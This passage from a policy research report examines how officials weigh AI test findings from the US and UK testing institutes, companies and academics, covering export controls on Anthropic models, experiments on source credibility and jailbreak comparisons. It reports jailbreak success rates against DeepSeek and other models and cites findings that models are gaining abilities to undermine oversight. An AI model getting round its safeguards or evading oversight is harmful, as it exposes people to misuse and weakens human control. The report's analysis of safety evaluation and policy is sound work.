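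Khanna's letter of 13 August, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), was the most direct. He asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted notice and the block on reports. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the committee, relied on "public reporting" for all four events. The letter shows the weakness of that approach, because it says in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him.

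Khanna mainly objected to the missing results on Chinese propaganda and censorship. He relied on the AI Action Plan, but its wording left the decision to publish to the Commerce Department. The purpose of the tests supported his case better. The government has little reason to hide from Americans how often a Chinese model repeats party talking points, and the security case for the halt hardly applies to such results.

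### The block on Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licences, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models already on sale, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

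Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, trace the decision to a warning from outside government, reportedly given to Bessent by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, about a jailbreak in Fable 5. Amodei refused a request to withdraw the models voluntarily, arguing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawal. On 26 June Commerce let about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak, and Lutnick warned that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate".

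CAISI's role is unclear. Transformer wrote that Fall had reportedly been briefed on the model's technical capabilities, but it did not report what CAISI's apparent test, days before the block, had covered or found. It concluded that the tests had little influence, based mostly on who took part in the decision. It cited a Politico list of seven officials who had weighed in on the White House's first response. The list included Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick, but not Fall. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

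This is reasonable evidence that Fall had little influence. It is weaker evidence that CAISI's findings had little influence, since Lutnick could have raised them himself. Transformer also noted that Anthropic's published safety documentation for the two models listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. But companies choose what to put in those documents, and CAISI's findings may have been confidential.

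CAISI's report could settle much of this, because the public record is consistent with three possibilities. If CAISI found that the jailbreak gave users serious help with hacking, officials had good evidence for the block, whoever made the decision. If CAISI agreed with Amodei that the jailbreak was narrow, officials overrode their own testers. If CAISI tested something else, such as the model's hacking skill without safeguards, its work had no bearing on the question officials faced.

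The condition that officials reportedly set at first is a better reason to think that evaluations mattered little. They told WIRED that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models. AISI had found jailbreaks in every system it examined for its Trends Report, so published government evidence already suggested that no company could give such a guarantee. The administration eventually accepted a fix for the one jailbreak instead.

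Before the controls ended, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and House Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin had asked Lutnick for the missing evidence. They wanted the department's technical evaluations and the "evidentiary thresholds" it had applied, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, from Liccardo's office. This was the most useful request in any of the letters, because having both would let Congress judge the test results against the thresholds.

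The same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted American organisations at the White House's request. The request came through Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices, and Transformer describes CAISI as only peripherally involved. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, complained that the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". He was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in the matter, but his role in writing the administration's policy made him an unlikely critic of it.

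### British testers and American models

AISI depends on the same companies, and its access to their models came into doubt in September. The Indian Express, citing reports from that month, wrote in October that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In a letter published in September, AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The letter confirmed that AISI lacked access to that model, but not who had decided to withhold it. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

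In October Narayan announced that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Gemini is made by Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. Narayan did not name all the models under test, so his statement does not establish that AISI had received Mythos 5.1 or anything else that Anthropic or OpenAI had been holding back. He was also speaking partly about the future when he said he was very confident that "we will be able to test the latest generation of models".

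A gap in access would distort the trend figures that ministers quote. In the earlier example of four models, the line of best scores ended at 50%. If the last company had withheld its model, the line would have stopped at 30% and progress would have appeared to stall. Because the Trends Report names no models, a reader could not tell whether progress had really slowed or the institute had not been given access to a model.

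The Indian Express reported Narayan as saying that a country dependent on other people's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last. Britain had recovered access through talks with the administration that had reportedly restricted it, which gives AISI a reason to avoid embarrassing Washington. However, AISI published unflattering results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late September, the month of the reported request, which is some evidence that it did not hold back.

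### Reporting to the White House

The White House became involved in running CAISI before the autumn reports about its staff. CNA, relaying The Information, reported on 12 October that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would be around the time Burns lost his job. Under the plan CNA described, the three senior officials who were to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official gave coordination problems with Commerce as the reason.

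The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November on reactions to the center's informal reporting line to the White House. Critics told the AP that decisions might become political and that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, saw a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

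Others thought the move could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos episode supports them, because CAISI's tests seem to have counted for little even though it was inside the department that imposed the controls. In July, Kratsios told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" to recruit people who can test models, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. So the administration appears to want the tests done, and the officials making the decisions are more likely to use results from testers who work close to them.

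But those results would be harder for anyone else to use. Cairncross is one of the officials who reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, and if both reports are right, CAISI's leaders would now work for him. The Associated Press reported no case of an altered finding. When CAISI and AISI both published on GLM-5.2, readers could see that each had independently found its hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6, so an altered result might have been noticed. Without publication, nobody can make that comparison, and CAISI's staff cannot show that their findings reached the White House unaltered.

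## Studies of how policymakers weigh the source of evidence

An official who hears a CAISI result without seeing the method has little to judge it by except the institute's name. Researchers have measured how much a name can affect officials' judgment by showing them identical text attributed to different authors. These studies mostly used research on subjects such as wages and schools, and only some included a government author.

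### The same text under another name

Doberstein, a Canadian researcher, ran one such experiment in the provincial government of British Columbia and described it in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?* Policy staff read excerpts of research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax policy for couples, and rated each on a four-step scale from "not credible at all" to "very credible". For half of the staff, Doberstein randomly switched the authors' names but left the text unchanged.

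A report by the Fraser Institute, a right-wing think tank, got the lowest average rating of the minimum wage excerpts when it carried the institute's name. When staff believed that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating rose by nearly 300%. When a paper by Toronto economists carried the name of a left-leaning think tank, its odds of a higher rating fell by 68%.

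Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a change in odds sounds bigger than the matching change in shares. If 30% of staff had found the Fraser report credible under its own name, a near-quadrupling of the odds would have raised that share to about 60%. If 60% had found the economists' paper credible, the think tank's name would have cut that share to about 32%. Both changes are large, given that the text stayed the same.

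Officials rated academics as more credible than think tanks, and think tanks as more credible than advocacy groups. *The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) reports the same pattern in three more provincial governments. Doberstein thought officials were right to be wary of advocacy but relied too much on the source's name and too little on the content.

He did not test a government author, and his results could support either of two guesses about how officials would treat one. They might treat AISI like a university, because it employs scientists and has no obvious ideology, or like a think tank with a known position, because it works for ministers who have one. The second guess seems more likely for CAISI, whose instructions include securing American dominance of AI standards.

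Civil servants in three American states compared pairs of programmes backed by different evidence, and they favoured those whose evidence came from independent government teams or university teams. This suggests that officials do not necessarily discount evidence from government authors, at least when they believe the team is independent.

The public may judge sources differently from policymakers. In early 2025, researchers in Finland showed 2,546 adults a policy report and randomly attributed it to the Finnish government, a university research group or a think tank. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the university's report about 8 points more likely to be true than the government's. They rated the think tank's report no higher than the government's. The 8-point gap probably overstates how much less the public would believe AISI than a university, because "the Finnish government" means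 elected politicians, whereas AISI is a technical body that reports to them.

### Credible, relevant and legitimate

In 2003 Cash and co-authors argued that scientific evidence influences officials' decisions when the people concerned see it as credible, relevant and legitimate. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on eruption warnings. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines the three terms and stresses that evidence needs all three qualities at once.

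Evidence is credible when it meets the technical standards of scientists in the field. Credibility depends on whether outsiders can inspect the work, and shouldn't depend on who employs the testers. CAISI's private benchmarks make inspection harder, and its halt on publication makes it nearly impossible. AISI's report on its July incident earns credibility by giving the number of runs and listing mistakes.

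**Relevant** evidence (Cash and co-authors called this salience) helps someone with a decision they face. A government institute should have its biggest advantage here, because its staff can find out what a minister has to decide and when. But the advantage isn't automatic. The two institutes' joint reports of 2024 were careful but gave officials no threshold at which to act.

**Legitimate** evidence comes from a fair process that considers the interests of the people it affects. Whether evidence seems legitimate depends on who is judging it. A British minister may see AISI as more legitimate than a company testing its own product. DeepSeek's developers would be unlikely to say the same of CAISI, which tested their models for Chinese Communist Party narratives but tested no model for American ones. Opposition politicians may also hesitate to trust a body that answers to ministers who have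 already ruled out the law they want.

Improving one quality of evidence can harm another. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* warns that scientists may simplify a question until rigorous methods can answer it, and end up with an answer that managers don't need. AISI's cyber ranges carry this risk. Leaving out defenders makes results easier to compare between models, but a bank wants to know what would happen with its defenders present.

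Cash and co-authors also argued for institutions that work between experts and decision-makers and translate for both. AISI and CAISI fit that description, so the theory gives some reason to expect governments to use their work, but it is less help in predicting how much. Case studies can show that the three qualities tend to accompany influence, but not how much relevance makes up for weak legitimacy or how much the author's name matters.

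### How far a result moves an official

Experiments with policymakers can measure influence directly, but most have varied something other than the evidence's author. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, came close to varying the author. The 2,079 participants, who worked for state and local education agencies in the United States, predicted how much an expansion of charter schools (publicly funded schools that run independently) would raise pupils' maths scores in an unnamed city. Nakajima then randomly gave them a forecast from other policymakers, an estimate from researchers, the same estimate with a short explanation of the method, or nothing, and they predicted again.

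The size of the change shows how much weight, w, a person put on the new information:

new belief = old belief + w × (reported result − old belief)

Participants put a weight of 35.5% on the researchers' estimate and 24.8% on their peers' forecast. The average participant initially expected a gain of 0.03 standard deviations (the usual unit for test scores), and the researchers reported 0.25. With a weight of 35.5%, that person's estimate would rise to about 0.11.

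This may not be purely a preference for academics over officials, because the two sources also reported different numbers. The policymakers' forecast was 0.04, almost exactly what the average participant already believed, while the researchers' figure was much more encouraging, so participants may have responded to the good news as well as to its source. Better evidence of a preference comes from an earlier step, when Nakajima asked participants which information they wanted before showing them any. About 60% chose the researchers, 34% chose their peers and 6% wanted neither.

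Six weeks later, the weight participants placed on the researchers' bare estimate had fallen to 7.2%, but it was still 20.2% among those who had also read how the researchers arrived at the estimate. This may be the study's most useful result for a testing institute, because a short account of the method did more to make the finding last than the researchers' name alone. Although the information shifted participants' beliefs, it made no significant difference when they later ranked priorities for their own agencies.

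Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, found that presenting research to mayors changed policy. They randomly invited some of a group of 1,818 Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session on trials showing that letters reminding people to pay their taxes work. Attending raised the chance that a mayor's municipality used such letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% used them.

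This is stronger evidence of instrumental use than anything in the documents about AISI and CAISI, because the uninvited mayors show what would have happened without the session. But the letters were cheap and hardly controversial, and only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. They all heard the findings from the same organisers, a trusted association of municipalities and researchers from well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues wrote that the credibility of different sources remained an open question.

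Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, also kept the source constant. They studied 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of two development banks. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. The study varied the size of a programme's reported effect and its margin of error. Participants changed their minds more after good news than after bad news, and paid too little attention to the margins of error. After reading the evidence, they were more certain than it justified, and their ranges of belief were 31% too narrow.

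Vivalt and Coville found that people responded better to precision when they saw the sample size instead of the margin of error, which bears on how an institute should present its scores. In the invented example in the first section, the 12-point gap between two models meant little with 100 exercises but more with 400. An official may take more notice of "400 exercises" than of "plus or minus 7 points".

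### What a recommendation is worth

Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024), in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, came closer to testing how policymakers weigh the source of evidence. They asked 172 policymakers and aid professionals to choose repeatedly between two programmes for increasing school enrolment. The programmes differed in their estimated effect, in how and where researchers had evaluated them, and in whether a local expert recommended them.

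Each extra percentage point of enrolment raised the odds that policymakers would choose a programme by 5%, while a local expert's recommendation raised them by about 30%. Because the 5% increases compound, this means policymakers were willing to give up 5.4 points of enrolment for the recommendation. That is a lot, since programmes of this kind typically raise enrolment by about 5 points. The estimate is uncertain, however, and is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

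Evidence from the policymaker's own country was worth slightly more, at 6.4 points. In a later World Bank version, Vivalt and colleagues put the two figures at 5.0 and 5.8.

The result suggests that British ministers might favour AISI because it is British, independently of its being part of government. The usual argument for local evidence is that findings may not carry over between countries, as when a school programme works in Kenya but fails in Peru. That argument is weaker for AI, because a model that can break into a network in London can also do so in Lima. A preference for home evidence about AI would have to come from something else, such as trust in the evaluators or confidence that they serve no foreign interest.

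### Evidence from inside and from the other side

Officials may use government evidence more than academic evidence even if they trust it less. According to the Institute for Government's *Government and academia* (2026), British departments have developed "increasingly sophisticated routes" for bringing expertise and evidence in-house, and commission outside research when they cannot fill a gap internally. Mihut et al. (2025) note that in British higher education policy, research funded by universities or research councils, as opposed to commissioned work, is only a fraction of what policymakers use.

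Convenience could explain much of this. Commissioned work answers the department's own question, and a colleague can explain it at short notice. An institute like AISI would have that advantage whatever it was called. Use of evidence also varies a great deal regardless of who produced it. *Evidence-based Practices and US State Government Civil Servants* (Cheng, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 323 civil servants in three American states and found that 54% considered practices backed by evidence useful in their budget, policy and contracting decisions.

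In the Finnish experiment, the university's advantage over the government appeared among people who did not support the governing parties, but was not significant among those who did. A government label may therefore weaken a finding most among the people ministers most need to persuade. This was a secondary analysis of citizens in one country, so it only hints at how Democrats in Congress, for example, would read a report from Trump's Commerce Department. Khanna's request for more of CAISI's results suggests that some Democrats can separate the testers from the administration.

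Researchers disagree about how readily policymakers change their beliefs. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* cites several studies in support of an emerging consensus that policymakers resist doing so and look for reasons to justify earlier choices. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of this in an experiment where Brazilian municipal officials estimated the effect of early childhood programmes. About a quarter of the officials, however, did not change their estimates at all. The findings may differ because the Brazilian officials had less at stake. They gave their estimates privately on a tablet, and nobody asked them to defend an earlier choice. British ministers have defended voluntary testing in Parliament for more than a year, so the pessimistic findings are probably the better guide to how they read evidence about it.

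### Counting citations

Another approach is to count how often policy documents cite each kind of author, but such a count is easy to misread because it ignores how much each kind publishes. Suppose a government institute publishes ten reports and officials cite eight, while universities publish 1,000 papers on the same subject and officials cite 80. The count would show ten times as many cited works from universities, even though officials were ten times as likely to cite any given institute report as any given university paper.

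Neither figure isolates the effect of authorship, because officials often cite work that they ordered. The White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so officials later cited the DeepSeek report partly because it covered what the administration had asked about. A count would also confuse repetition with influence, since the British ministers' stock line about "over 30" tested models would be counted each time they used it. It would also miss private briefings and unpublished evaluations.

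Sorting the citations into instrumental, conceptual and symbolic uses would improve the count, but it would not show whether officials would have cited the same finding if it had come from a university.

### An experiment that would isolate government authorship

None of the experiments above used a finding about AI. To learn whether government authorship makes such a finding more persuasive, researchers would need to give officials the same result attributed to different authors and compare how the officials use it.

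Doberstein's method relied on false names. Misleading officials about who had tested a live security risk would be harder to justify than misleading them about a minimum wage report. Researchers could avoid this by having several teams run the same agreed test on the same model, then using a result that every team had reproduced. Each official would read one paragraph with identical wording, numbers and margin of error, attributed truthfully to one of four authors:

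- the official's own government institute, such as AISI for a British official;
- another country's government institute, such as CAISI;
- a university team;
- the company that developed the model.

Comparing the home institute with the university would show what government authorship adds. The university should be domestic, because national loyalty could explain part of any gap if it were foreign. Comparing the home and foreign government institutes would show how much of the effect comes from the institute being domestic.

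Officials would estimate the chance that the model can complete a particular cyberattack before and after reading. The two estimates would give the weight from Nakajima's formula. Since every group sees the same number, a difference in weights could only come from the author or from chance. The main outcome should be a decision, such as whether the officials' department should delay using the model. The researchers would ask again after six weeks.

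Suppose that 50% of officials would choose delay after reading the university's version and 60% after reading the government's. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual standard, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384 people

Comparing the home institute with three other authors requires three tests, each of which could produce a false positive by chance. Raising the critical value from 1.96 to 2.39 corrects for this and increases the required sample to about 510 officials per group, or about 2,040 across the four groups. If the true gap were only five points, the total would be about 8,300.

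Studies of officials in general can reach these numbers. Nakajima's 2,079 participants would be just enough to detect the ten-point gap, and the experiment in *Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence* invited nearly 9,000 officials in Peru, India and Tanzania. But far too few people decide AI policy for a study of them to reach these numbers. Asking each person to make several choices would help. Vivalt and colleagues collected more than 900 choices from 172 people this way. The results would still describe ordinary civil servants better than ministers.

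Whether the finding is alarming or reassuring also matters, because a company seems to be acting against its interests when it reports a danger in its own model but not when it reports that the model is safe. Half the officials should therefore read an alarming result and half a reassuring one. Testing whether the effect of authorship differs between the two halves takes about four times as many people as testing for an overall effect of the same size. The same is true of testing whether the effect differs between supporters and opponents of the governing party.

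Even a perfect version of such a study would measure only the effect of the name on the page. AISI's influence may depend more on its access to unreleased models and its staff's direct access to ministers. Testing that would require a trial like the Brazilian one, in which researchers randomly assign public bodies to receive the same briefing from either AISI or a university, then check a year later which had changed their defences.

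## Comparable findings from government, companies and academics

Without an experiment, the best way to judge whether authorship affects how officials respond to a finding is to look at cases where a government institute and another source reported similar findings and officials could react to both. The findings on DeepSeek's weak safeguards, the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview and the danger of losing control of AI all qualify to some degree. In each case, more than the author differed, and in one case the other differences were so large that the comparison provides almost no evidence about the effect of authorship.

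### DeepSeek's safeguards

Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, published its test of DeepSeek's R1 on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the model's release and eight months before CAISI's evaluation. Its researchers and academics at the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, the public collection that CAISI had used on Sonnet the previous autumn, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one.

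| Model | Tester | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Cisco | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Cisco | 96% |
| GPT-4o | Cisco | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Cisco | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cisco | 36% |
| o1-preview | Cisco | 26% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | CAISI | 94% |
| American reference models | CAISI | 8% |

The two testers' results for DeepSeek agree. Fifty successes in 50 attempts imply a true success rate of about 93% to 100% for attacks on R1. CAISI's 94% falls within that range, even though CAISI tested a later version of R1 with a different attack.

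Cisco's results are more informative about American models because Cisco gave a score for each model. Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, did almost as badly as R1, which supports Hartford's suspicion that weak safeguards are common among open models in general. CAISI's press release shows only a gap between the two countries, while Cisco's table also shows a 70-point gap among American models. CAISI tested newer American models, so both results could be accurate for their dates.

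In February 2025, academics led by a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported that R1 was much less safe than OpenAI's o3-mini. That month Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, said on a podcast that a DeepSeek model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's tests for dangerous information about biological weapons. He gave no scores to support the claim.

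This is the best matched of the three comparisons because DeepSeek's parameters were public, so nobody needed special access. Timing should have favoured Cisco, which published while R1 was front-page news. CAISI had other advantages, since it tested three DeepSeek models, measured hijacking and cost as well as jailbreaks, and published on White House instructions with a statement from a Cabinet secretary.

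Governments made little use of the outside tests. Most of the foreign and state restrictions on DeepSeek came after Cisco's results, but none of the governments that imposed them gave jailbreaks as a reason. Among the officials who later cited CAISI, only Budd clearly cited it for a finding that outsiders had already published.

Budd's case is also the closest to a controlled comparison, because he wrote about DeepSeek both before and after the evaluation. He cited press and company evidence in 2025 and CAISI's in 2026. His second letter asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, and nobody else's test of DeepSeek would have supported that request, so the change is weak evidence that he preferred a government source.

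### Anthropic's claims about Mythos and AISI's tests

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations so that they could use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them.

AISI tested a different claim from Anthropic's, although its results, published within eight days, read like a confirmation. Anthropic's claim was about finding unknown flaws in real, well-maintained software. AISI measured whether the model could solve set exercises and work its way through a simulated network that nobody was defending. Success in AISI's tests makes Anthropic's claim more believable, because both tasks require an understanding of how software fails. But a model could complete the whole simulated attack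 without having found a new flaw in an operating system.

Outsiders could not easily check the larger claim. Anthropic could not publish the details of unfixed flaws without helping attackers, and university researchers outside the selected group could not run the model. There is therefore no academic finding to compare with the other two.

AISI ran the same tests on earlier models, including those of Anthropic's competitors, and stated the main limit of its result. A buyer would want both the comparison and the caveat from someone other than the seller. Kendall and Jarvis cited both AISI and Anthropic in their letter to business. Bailey credited Anthropic when he talked about the whole cyber risk world cracking open, while Ofcom's Black and the BIS relied on AISI's tests.

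Officials who had to justify something in writing tended to cite AISI's tests, perhaps because a public body's published test is safer to cite to regulated companies than a developer's announcement about its own product. Four examples are too few to support a firm conclusion.

AISI's test of GPT-5.5 gives some idea of how much Anthropic's publicity mattered. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack three times in ten, the same score AISI had recorded for the April version of Mythos Preview, but the reaction was quieter. The clearest official response was a footnote in Bailey's letter to Hillier, although the regulators' joint statement in May may also have drawn on the result. The novelty had worn off by then, so Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain the whole difference, but a government result evidently did not produce a response as large as April's by itself.

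A company's finding can also influence politicians when no government has tested it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human involvement, and blamed a group that it thought was sponsored by the Chinese state. Within hours, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy demanded that Congress make AI regulation "a national priority tomorrow", according to Common Dreams' *Wake the F Up. This Is Going to Destroy Us*. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, used the report to criticise the industry's campaign for a federal ban on state AI laws. He had already spent two years getting a state AI law passed, so his use of the report was symbolic.

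Security researchers were less impressed. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group told Ars Technica, in remarks quoted by Common Dreams, that he refused to believe the attackers had got the models to do things "that nobody else can". An outside tester with access could have answered him by running the same kind of attack. AISI did something close to that for Mythos five months later. The best argument for having such a body is probably that it can settle doubts about a company's own account.

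### The Commons in September and the letter in November

On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who was still at the company, replied that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon's post went viral (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #81*), and public attention grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown.

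Burnham faced Prime Minister's Questions the same day, and news reports put his words beside the researchers' warnings. The table shows why it would be a mistake to contrast his mild reply in September with his alarm in November and credit AISI's letter with the difference.

| | 9 September | 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | AI could kill everyone, with a probability above 10% within a decade | AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control it, though the directors were "highly uncertain" |
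| Who gave it | Two Anthropic researchers, on social media | AISI's directors, in a letter to Burnham |
| What Burnham was responding to | Davey's question about a model that Anthropic had withheld from AISI | The letter itself, which he read aloud |
| Setting | A short exchange in the Commons | A long committee hearing |
| Recent events | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July | A cyberattack had hit the DWP the week before |
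| Private conversations | None reported | Amodei and Hassabis, two days before |
| His words | AI "poses risks to our national security" and could also help | The world was at "the tipping point" |

In the exchange that LBC reported, nobody asked Burnham about Coxon or Hubinger, so his answer cannot show that he dismissed them. He was agreeing with Davey about national security. The comparison would be much better if Davey had read out Hubinger's number.

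Even then, a listener would have had reasons to weigh the two warnings differently. Coxon had given up his job, which lends his warning some credibility because people rarely do that to exaggerate. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in a listing that AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon insisted that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt", evidently expecting the accusation. AISI's directors had no shares to sell and made a much more modest claim.

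Hubinger had written that "we do not yet have a plan" for making superintelligence act as people intend. Burnham's office answered the researchers through a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who told reporters that Britain had the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally" and that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. This is a symbolic use of the institute, because the government cited none of its findings on the problem Hubinger had raised.

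Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded to the warnings at once by writing to Burnham and the heads of the UN and OECD to call for a new treaty. He noted that opinions ranged from the end of humanity to "'marketing hype' pre-IPO" and concluded, "Either way, governments must now step in." His argument depended little on whether the warnings were right or on who employed the people who made them.

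The DWP attack is the hardest of the other causes to separate from the letter. Burnham thought AI tools had enabled it, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that this was not a completed forensic finding. According to the same report, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, mostly against weaknesses that defenders already knew about. Because his own benefits department had just gone offline, Burnham needed less persuading about AI, with or without the letter. The Straits Times reported that he found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office in July.

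### Findings with more than one author

Some evidence is hard to classify as government, company or academic work. AISI staff worked with academics at Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT on the institute's best-known paper on persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025. In the study, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better prompting increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

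An official could accurately call this an AISI study, an Oxford study or a paper in *Science*, and the choice would be evidence of which name the official expects the audience to respect. The paper was peer reviewed, whereas ministers and regulators used AISI's blog posts on Mythos and GPT-5.5 without that check. But ministers had less reason to cite the paper, because political persuasion was not among the priorities Kyle listed when he renamed the institute.

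The International AI Safety Report also has mixed origins. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, led its academic authors, but the British government commissioned it after the Bletchley summit and AISI staff ran its secretariat. In his letter about the renaming, Kyle relied on this report for the possibility that AI models themselves could be dangerous, not only people misusing them. He also wrote of a clear upward trend in capabilities relevant to national security, which AISI's tests had measured. He seems to have cited whoever had studied each question, and in February 2025 AISI had published little on loss of control.

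A House of Lords Library briefing quotes the international report on systems that show "rudimentary versions" of the ability to undermine oversight. It also quotes AISI's finding that some of the abilities a model would need to evade control are improving. In March 2026 Narayan told an MP that "many experts" took the risk seriously, without naming any.

In AISI's November letter, the directors pointed out that AI companies themselves were warning that the technology might already be crossing safety thresholds, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which relays Politico. A minister who quotes that passage is citing a government institute's account of what companies believe about their own products.

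Company safety documents can also contain government findings. Developers publish a system card, or model card, with each major model, describing its abilities and the tests it went through. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. The companies chose which of AISI's findings to publish, how to word them and how much to say about the fixes. The peer who told the Lords in June that AISI had got round the models' safeguards may have taken the claim from one of these documents.

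A developer that publishes an unflattering result acts against its own interest, so readers can reasonably believe the weaknesses it reports, but they cannot infer that it has reported them all. If AISI published its own short list of weaknesses for each model after the developer had fixed them, readers could compare the two lists, and an omission would embarrass the developer.

### Authority, access, proximity or agreement

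AISI's evidence might influence ministers because they trust a public scientific body, because AISI sees things others can't, because its staff work nearby, or because its findings suit the ministers.

Trust in the institute's name explains some of the record. The Cabinet Office spokesperson answered a frightening story by citing only its name. The sponsor of a planned bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, writing for PoliticsHome, cited Geoffrey Irving, who had until recently been AISI's chief scientist. Critics of the government evidently also see value in a link to the institute, even through someone who has left it.

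On the question of binding law, ministers mostly answered AISI's findings as they answered other people's, which suggests they were not deferring to its authority. In May 2026 an MP cited warnings from leading scientists, industry figures and Nobel laureates and asked for enforceable standards. Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026) records Narayan's reply that existing rules already apply where AI is used and that a new act would bring more chatbots under the law on illegal content. A month later the peer cited AISI's findings about Fable and got the same kind of answer. After AISI's letter, Burnham set out principles but still proposed no law on developers, and the journalist Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws".

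AISI's access explains more of the Mythos case than its authority does. It could report on a restricted model within days, which no university could do. But access can't be the whole explanation, because developers have the most. AISI's narrower advantage is that it can run the same test on several companies' unreleased models.

There is good evidence that being close to ministers matters. Transformer reports that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also served as the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Narayan has described the aim as "building scientific capability inside government". The most direct evidence comes from Burnham's testimony to the Liaison Committee. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now "extremely relieved" that he had. He credited Narayan, a colleague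 who sat in the same meetings, with greatly improving everyone's understanding of the issues over the previous few months. He did not credit a particular test with changing his mind.

AISI's closeness to ministers doesn't extend to Parliament. In a letter published by UK Parliament in September 2026, a Commons committee studying AI, business and the workforce complained that AISI had taken almost two months to confirm a request to meet, then proposed a date when MPs would be away. Sharing a department doesn't guarantee influence either. CAISI appears to have played only a small part in the Commerce Department's block on Mythos and Fable.

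The remaining explanation is that officials use findings that support what they already wanted. This accounts well for the measures they choose, since every British response has been compatible with voluntary cooperation with developers, but badly for Burnham's attention to the subject, because he admits he started out unconvinced. Narayan's case is harder to fit. Well before he became a minister, he told a conference that catastrophic and near-term risks both deserved attention, according to Transformer's *Britain’s new AI minister actually ‘gets’ AI*. He therefore agreed with much of the warning, yet in office he went on defending voluntary testing. AISI's evidence seems to have done far more to persuade officials that its findings are true than to make them want the legislation that admirers of its work favour.

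### When officials preferred someone else's evidence

Officials have several times passed over a government finding for a private one, which suggests that a government's name is not decisive. A warning from Amazon's chief executive reportedly set off the American block on Mythos and Fable. In their letters about Chinese models, Cotton relied on Booz Allen, and Garbarino and Moolenaar relied on a blogging site, for points close to CAISI's published work.

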